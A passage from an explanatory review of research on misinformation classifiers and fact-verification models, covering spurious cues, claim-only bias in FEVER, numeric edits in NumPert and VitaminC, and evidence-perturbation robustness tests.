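Wan and colleagues mainly tested cues rather than facts. They sorted existing posts by sentiment, style, topic and perplexity, and also had a language model rewrite posts to add a cue. For tone, the model wrote a formal and an informal version of every post. The training set might then contain formal versions of all the true posts and informal versions of all the false ones, and the test set the reverse. They did the same for positive and negative sentiment and for simple and complex words.

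With this design, accuracy can fall far below 50%, because a detector that judged posts only by tone would get every test post wrong. A detector that ignored tone would do about as well as before. The table gives average percent accuracy over 16 collections.

| Detector | Ordinary data | Sentiment reversed | Tone reversed | Word choice reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, prompted | 53.9 | 51.9 | 54.3 | 54.3 |
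| Llama 3, prompted | 58.8 | 52.6 | 56.4 | 56.9 |
| BERT, trained | 78.1 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| DeBERTa, trained | 80.2 | 19.2 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

Three trained detectors designed to resist such biases also collapsed, to between 6.8% and 17.0%.

The rewriting itself accounts for only a small part of the fall. Wan and colleagues also asked the language model to write as a young or old person, or as a man or woman. Human experts could barely tell which it had attempted, so these versions contained almost no usable cue and serve as an unintended control. BERT's accuracy on them fell only from 78.1% to about 74%. There is also direct evidence that the detectors had learned to recognize sentiment. After training on posts in which sentiment correlated with the label, DeBERTa became noticeably better at classifying the sentiment of unrelated texts, without being trained to do so.

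In these training sets the cue predicted the label perfectly, which rarely happens in real collections. The experiment shows that a trained detector will rely on a perfect cue even if that means ignoring everything else in the post. The collapse does not measure how much an ordinary misinformation classifier relies on tone. When the researchers rewrote the posts without tying a cue to the label, accuracy changed only slightly.

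The prompted language models had no training set from which to learn the false pattern, so they had no learned pattern for the test to reverse. Wan and colleagues suggest that these models stayed steady because they attend to deeper meaning. But random guessing would also give steady scores, and the models scored 54% and 59% on ordinary data, not far above chance.

The proposed remedy, called SMF, has a language model rewrite every post before it reaches the detector, both in training and in use. The model can paraphrase the post, summarise it or give it a neutral tone.

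| Detector | Sentiment reversed, best version of SMF | Tone reversed, best version of SMF | Word choice reversed, best version of SMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 40.0 | 58.6 | 63.4 |
| DeBERTa | 45.4 | 52.5 | 56.9 |

The largest relative improvement was 838%, for a detector called DISC that rose from 6.8% to 63.9%, still below the 78.4% it scored on ordinary data. Both detectors in the table remained below 50% when sentiment was reversed, so much of the cue evidently survived the rewriting. Combining two kinds of rewriting worked better in a test on tweets about vaccines. DeBERTa's accuracy with sentiment reversed rose from 44.8% with the neutral version alone to 69.2% when a summary was added.

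SMF can also make a detector less accurate when there is no strong cue to remove. It lowered BERT's accuracy by about two points on the versions that imitated people of different ages, and Wan and colleagues think the rewriting may sometimes have altered the truth of a post. A summary could easily drop the one figure that made a post false. Even a perfect rewrite only removes information, so a detector that reads the Kerala post in a neutral tone still cannot check the count.

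## Results for models that compare a claim with evidence

Changing 1,204 to 4,204 is a fairer test for an evidence-based verifier that has Kerala's bulletin than for a text-only classifier, because the bulletin contains the correct count. In most of the experiments below, the researchers supplied the evidence themselves, so a poor search can't explain a wrong verdict.

Large language models that are given good evidence reject most claims containing an ordinary wrong number. But some verifiers do well on unedited claims without comparing the numbers, and training on edited claims can teach a model a rule that fails once the test changes.

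### Verifiers that barely needed the evidence

Many early verifiers were trained on FEVER, a collection of 185,000 short claims with evidence from Wikipedia. Annotators produced its false claims by altering true ones. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues trained BERT on the claims alone. It chose correctly among "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information" 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. The leading system that used the evidence scored only about 8 percentage points higher.

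Much of this came from the annotators' habits. They often made a sentence false by negating it, so 83% of the uses of "did not" in the training data were in refuted claims. General knowledge seems to have mattered less. Pretrained word vectors carry some knowledge of the world, but when Schuster and colleagues replaced them with random ones in another claim-only model, its accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 54.1%.

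In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), adding the evidence raised RoBERTa's score on FEVER from 61.5% with the claims alone to 88.9%. But when the "not enough information" cases were removed, RoBERTa scored 79.1% with the claims alone.

Schuster and colleagues built a symmetric test set to remove the advantage models get from the claim's wording. For each original pair of claim and evidence, they wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that stated the opposite facts. They then matched each claim with each piece of evidence, which gave four combinations.

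| | Evidence: he played for the Lakers for 13 seasons | Evidence: he played for the Giants and no other team |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | Refuted (original pair) | Supported |
| Claim: Magic Johnson played for the Lakers | Supported | Refuted |

Each claim is supported once and refuted once. A model that uses only the claim gives the same answer across each row, so it gets exactly two of the four claim-evidence pairs right. Knowledge of basketball doesn't help, because the correct label depends on the evidence provided.

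The full set has 956 pairs, built from 239 originals. Two people labelled 285 of the pairs and agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time. The leading system, NSMN, scored 81.8% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims but 58.7% on the new pairs, where guessing would give 50%. BERT fell from 86.2% to 58.3%. NSMN had labelled all 239 originals correctly, so unusually hard originals don't explain its low score.

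Some of the drop may have occurred because half of the evidence is invented. BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia, so its predictions may have reflected what it learned there rather than an invented passage, such as one that put Magic Johnson on the wrong team. The drop is still large enough to suggest that these verifiers relied heavily on the wording of the claim.

Reducing that reliance during training helped only partly. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) trained a claim-only model alongside the verifier, so that learning the cue did less to reduce the verifier's training loss. This raised BERT's score on the symmetric set by 9.8 points, to about 66%.

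The problem also occurs outside FEVER. Usmanova and colleagues found that on ClimateCheck, a logistic regression given only the words of the claim did better than the top two systems from a 2025 fact-checking competition, although poor search results probably lowered those systems' scores.

### Edits that should not matter

A language model that receives only a prompt has not trained on FEVER's labels in the same way, but it can still be sensitive to wording. In *FactEval*, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) made 16 kinds of edit to FEVER claims, all meant to preserve the correct label, and left the evidence unchanged. One changes "number 23" to "number twenty-three", another introduces a typo, and another replaces letters with digits, turning the band name "Scandal" into "5candal".

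One study found that even simple edits misled three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and a BERT model trained on FEVER. The models are small by current standards, and some edits could change a claim's meaning. For example, shuffling its words at random could reverse who did what.

A verifier that tends to answer "false" whenever a number is written in words will seem to detect the error in "four thousand two hundred and four". The tester therefore also needs to check how it answers when the claim contains the correct number, "one thousand two hundred and four".

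### Changing the numbers in real claims

*NumPert* includes both versions for several kinds of edit. Aarnes and Setty gave eight language models real numerical claims with evidence from fact-checking sources, after removing the summaries that stated a verdict. Three models ran both with and without extended reasoning, making eleven set-ups. The table shows results for prompts without worked examples.

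| Text | Correct label | Claims | GPT-5 accuracy | Lowest and highest of all set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited true claim | True | 260 | 76.2% | 71.5%, 87.4% |
| Wrong approximation | False | 170 | 93.5% | 68.2%, 95.3% |
| Wrong range | False | 188 | 92.0% | 75.0%, 93.1% |
| Random replacement | False | 213 | 89.2% | 78.9%, 96.7% |
| Wrong number in words | False | 213 | 86.4% | 56.3%, 86.4% |
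| Minus sign added | False | 51 | 33.3% | 25.5%, 62.7% |
| Number masked | False | 213 | 19.7% | 10.6%, 25.8% |

The worst results come from masks and minus signs, the two edits that people are least likely to make. They account for a quarter of the false variants but 72% of GPT-5's errors on false variants. On the other four kinds of edit combined, GPT-5 was right about 90% of the time. Quoting only the fall from 76.2% to 19.7% therefore gives a misleading impression of how often GPT-5 misses a wrong number.

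The masked claims are also a questionable test, since hiding a figure doesn't make a claim false. In one example, "#" signs replaced the figure in a claim that state offices had spent more than a certain sum on vehicles. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated the signs as a placeholder, found a figure of over $11 million in the evidence and accepted the claim, which is a reasonable way to handle a blank.

Aarnes and Setty also tried a prompt with one short example of each edit, labelled "false". Qwen3-32B's score on masked claims rose from 16.4% to 67.6%, while Gemini's rose only from 25.8% to 29.1%. One example is unlikely to have taught Qwen3-32B much about comparing numbers, so it probably improved by learning how the test scores masked claims.

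In principle, the mistake with minus signs is clearer, because unemployment of −4% contradicts a report of 4%, but the result comes from only 51 claims.

Extended reasoning did not reliably prevent mistakes. In one edited claim, about 34,000 veterans had lost out on health insurance, while the highest estimate in the evidence was 23,000. Qwen3-32B produced nearly 7,000 tokens of reasoning, in which the 23,000 figure appeared 198 times, and still got the verdict wrong. Wrong answers generally came with longer reasoning than right ones, although difficult claims may cause both the longer reasoning and the errors.

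### A tendency to answer "false"

GPT-5 scores higher after most number changes than before them. For example, it scores 76.2% on the true originals and 93.5% on the wrong approximations. The first score measures how often it answers "true" and the second how often it answers "false", so the difference does not show a useful improvement.

GPT-5 leans towards answering "false". It got 95.2% of the unedited false claims right, but only 76.2% of the true ones. A fairer comparison uses the edits that change the form of a number without making it wrong. The next table shows how often two models answered "false" to the true and false versions of each edit.

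| Edit | GPT-5, still true | GPT-5, made false | Gemini 2.5 Flash, still true | Gemini 2.5 Flash, made false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | 24.7% | 93.5% | 39.3% | 95.3% |
| Range | 26.6% | 92.0% | 56.1% | 93.1% |
| Number in words | 23.0% | 86.4% | 20.2% | 83.6% |

GPT-5 answered "false" 63 to 69 percentage points more often when the number was wrong than when it was right. This is strong evidence that it used the value, unlike the text-only classifiers that hardly reacted to a changed fact. Gemini had the highest score of any set-up on wrong ranges, at 93.1%, but it also rejected more than half of the correct ranges. Much of its high score therefore reflects a tendency to reject ranges, whether or not they are correct.

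Pair accuracy, which requires the right label on both the original and the variant, would show this more directly. *NumPert* does not report it, but the separate scores are enough to calculate a range. If a model is right on a share *p* of the originals and *q* of the variants, its pair accuracy is at least *p* + *q* − 1 and at most the smaller of *p* and *q*. For GPT-5 and random replacement, the range is 65% to 76%, assuming the claims that could be edited were about as hard as the rest. The 89.2% in the first table is well above this range because it includes variants that GPT-5 rightly rejected after wrongly rejecting the original claims.

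### Training that made a verifier worse

The newer GPT-5.4 Pro did little better when Aarnes and Setty repeated the test in 2026 with a slightly different selection of claims. They also trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, on different mixtures of claims. They used QLoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. Each training row in the table below shows Qwen3-8B's results on claims that it didn't see in training. All figures are percent accuracy.

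| Model | True originals | Wrong approximation | Wrong number in words | Wrong range | Random replacement | Minus sign | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, no extra training | 78.1 | 92.7 | 86.1 | 93.4 | 90.1 | 39.2 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 86.4 | 85.1 | 69.6 | 82.4 | 87.0 | 27.3 | 8.9 |
| Trained on unedited claims | 95.8 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 7.7 | 5.6 |
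| Trained on unedited claims and all edits | 93.2 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 95.8 | 99.5 | 98.1 | 100.0 |
| Same, but without masks | 93.6 | 95.7 | 95.8 | 96.8 | 97.2 | 98.1 | 13.4 |

The third row is probably the best example in this literature of how high accuracy can mislead. After training on ordinary claims, Qwen classified 95.8% of the true originals correctly, up from 86.4%, and 96.8% of the false originals. But when the number in a true claim was changed to a wrong one, it still answered "true" about nine times in ten, even though the evidence contained the correct figure.

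Before this training, Qwen had rejected between 70% and 87% of the ordinary wrong numbers, so the training made it stop using a comparison it could already make. After it, Qwen's pair accuracy on any of these edits can't exceed 12.5%. A developer who looked only at the unedited test claims would have seen no sign of this problem.

Aarnes and Setty suggest that the model learned to confirm the surface form of a claim because it was never trained on a plausible claim with an inconsistent number. That explains why it missed the edits, but not how it distinguished true originals from false ones so well. The evidence came from fact-checking sources, and an article debunking a claim probably reads differently from one confirming it, even without its summary. The model could have learned to classify claims by the article's tone and ignore the figure. Aarnes and Setty didn't test this, and they acknowledge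 that they don't know what the trained models focus on.

### Training on the edits

Adding edited claims to the training data largely solved the problem on this test. The model trained on all the edits labelled 97.7% of the false variants correctly and still recognised 93.2% of the true originals. A version trained only on edited claims reached 98.7% on the false variants.

Average scores exaggerate the trained models' advantage over larger models. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 88.4% after this training, compared with 74.0% for GPT-5.4 Pro, mainly because it scored 99.5% on masks and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 17.0%. GPT-5.4 Pro was clearly better on wrong approximations, ranges and numbers in words. Without masks and minus signs, the trained 8-billion-parameter model had a much smaller lead, scoring about 97% to GPT-5.4 Pro's roughly 90%.

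Masks were the only edit that the model could not handle without training on them. It scored 13.4% on masked claims when Aarnes and Setty left masks out of the training data and 100% when they included them. This fits the idea that calling a masked claim "false" is a convention that a model has to learn from examples. Leaving out numbers written as words also lowered accuracy on false claims of that type, to 62.0%, which is below the score before any training. Leaving out approximations or random replacements made little difference to accuracy on the false variants of those types.

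Models trained on only one kind of edit often learned a crude rule. After training on random replacement alone, the model rejected 93.7% of wrong ranges but accepted only 18.4% of correct ones. It had apparently learned to reject numbers that weren't copied exactly from the evidence. A tester who used only the wrong ranges would have concluded that the model could compare values.

The benefits partly carried over to other collections. On Spanish claims, the model trained on all the English edits labelled 97.1% of the newly false claims correctly. The untrained model gave readable answers for a minority of these claims, and 73.7% of those answers were correct. Accuracy on claims that stayed true hardly changed, at 79.6% and 79.0%. On AVeriTeC, an English collection of real claims, the two models were about equally accurate when both gave a readable answer. The trained model always gave one,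 but the untrained model gave none for 37.5% of the items.

### Does the model compare numbers or recognise edits?

A model trained on thousands of scripted edits could learn to recognise the script's output. To test this, Aarnes and Setty grouped the edited claims by how far the new number was from the old one. They argue that a model that only recognised edits would improve equally at all distances, or most for the conspicuous changes. Instead, the gain in percentage points was largest for changes of up to 25%.

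The argument is weaker than it seems because the untrained model was already right on 96.7% of the largest changes, so training could add at most 3.3 points. The last column of this table, calculated from the reported figures, shows the share of the untrained model's errors that training removed.

| Size of the change | Before training | After training | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value preserved | 90.2% | 96.1% | 60% |
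| Up to 10% | 88.0% | 95.5% | 62% |
| 10% to 25% | 90.1% | 98.6% | 85% |
| 25% to 50% | 94.1% | 99.4% | 90% |
| 50% to 100% | 94.1% | 98.8% | 80% |
| Over 100% | 96.7% | 99.6% | 88% |

Measured this way, the training helped less with changes of up to 10% than with any larger change. This doesn't prove that the model was recognising edits, since close numbers are harder for any method to tell apart, but it doesn't rule it out either. The groups also include many claims that were false before editing, for which "false" was the right answer whatever the new number was.

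The edits that have both a true and a false version give better evidence. "About 1,200" and "about 1,800" look equally edited, so the model can't separate them by recognising the script's style. It accepted 89.2% of the correct approximations and rejected 95.7% of the wrong ones, with similar results for ranges and numbers in words, so it must have used the values in those cases. Random replacements, minus signs and masks have no true version in this test, so the near-perfect scores on them could come from recognising the edit.

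### When the evidence changes and the claim does not

Verifiers also have to handle new evidence. As Schuster and colleagues pointed out in 2019, the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had never won Wimbledon was true until she won it that July. A verifier given the updated Wikipedia page should change its verdict even though the claim is the same.

VitaminC pairs claims with Wikipedia sentences from before and after a revision. From its real revisions, Aarnes and Setty selected those that changed a number, and found 5,227 pairs in which one version of the sentence supports the claim and the other refutes it. Here pair accuracy is the share of claims that the model labels correctly with both versions of the sentence. Aarnes and Setty compared four versions of Qwen3-8B, and also tested the trained ones on QuanTemp, the collection from which they had made the edited claims.

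| Extra training | VitaminC accuracy | VitaminC pair accuracy | QuanTemp accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 84.3% | Not reported |
| Edited claims | 78.4% | 54.5% | 97.5% |
| Revised evidence | 98.1% | 96.6% | 80.9% |
| Both | 98.3% | 97.2% | 98.2% |

The model that had done very well on edited claims now did much worse than the model with no extra training. Its pair accuracy fell by nearly 30 points. It wrongly accepted the claim in 31.5% of pairs and wrongly rejected it in 15.0%. The model with no extra training made the two mistakes about equally often, in 8.4% and 8.8% of pairs.

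The model's errors suggest that it had learned to check only whether the numbers in the claim and the evidence roughly match. For example, it accepted the claim that a film had "grossed more than $25 million" when the evidence gave $24.9 million. Checking for a rough match would work very well on the edited claims, because the script made claims false by moving their numbers away from the evidence. It fails when the claim sets a limit and the number in the evidence falls just short of it.

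Explaining in the prompt that a number must satisfy a limit, not just come close to it, partly fixed the problem, raising pair accuracy from 54.5% to 69.2%. Asking the model to extract and compare the numbers step by step lowered accuracy to 46.2%. The model gave only a verdict, as it had been trained to do, without the requested reasoning.

The drop has two other possible causes. The untrained model usually wrote several hundred tokens of reasoning before answering, so it had more opportunity to work out the comparison. The trained model had also learned from passages with a median length of 535 words, while VitaminC's evidence is a single sentence of about 26 words. Neither difference on its own would explain why most of the errors were claims the model should have rejected but accepted, or why so many involved limits.

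Training on VitaminC's revisions instead produced a model that did well on VitaminC but scored only 80.9% on QuanTemp, where always answering "false" would score 86.9%. Training on both kinds of data worked best. That model reached 97.2% pair accuracy on VitaminC and 98.2% accuracy on QuanTemp, slightly better than the specialised model on each test.

A model can pass a test by learning a rule that suits the kinds of edits used to make it, even if the claims are new. Joint training removed the failure that Aarnes and Setty found, but both of their tests resemble the joint model's training data. A stronger test would use a kind of change that the model has never trained on, such as a conversion from miles to kilometres or an error in a date calculation. Aarnes and Setty say that their tests do not cover unit conversions or date arithmetic.

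### Misleading evidence

In VitaminC, the correct label changes with the evidence. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, instead kept the correct label fixed and damaged the evidence by deleting random sentences, deleting the sentences most similar to the claim, replacing sentences with unrelated ones, or altering details in the sentences most similar to the claim. The tests used two small language models and 190 claims in each of four languages. Nearly all the English claims were false.

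Altering details in the evidence lowered scores the most. With undamaged English evidence, Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.0%. Deleting 40% of the most relevant sentences lowered its score to 55.8%, while altering details in 40% of them lowered it to 22.1%, and in 70% of them to 16.8%. In German, altering details in 40% of the sentences lowered Llama's score from 70.5% to 30.5%, but replacing sentences with unrelated ones lowered it only to 66.8%.

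Shah concludes that verifiers fail most severely on subtly altered evidence that looks relevant. That is true if the aim is a correct verdict about the world, but the scores are hard to interpret as a measure of how well the models read evidence, because Shah counted only "refuted" as correct. If an edit makes a passage support a false claim, a model that answers "supported" has read the passage properly but is marked wrong. A model that ignored the evidence and always answered "refuted" would have scored perfectly throughout.

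Some evidence suggests that the models were following the altered text. Shah had other language models rate the answers for logic, use of the evidence provided and three kinds of bias. DeepSeek R1's rating of Llama's English answers fell only from 19 to 15.5 out of 25, while Llama's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 16.8%. The rating fell so little partly because the bias scores changed little, but we would expect this gap if many of the "wrong" verdicts were fair readings of bad evidence.

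A tester could separate the two problems by recording a second expected label for each item, based only on what the altered evidence supports. If a model's verdicts match that label, the solution is to find better sources or check them against one another. If they match neither label, the problem is in the model.
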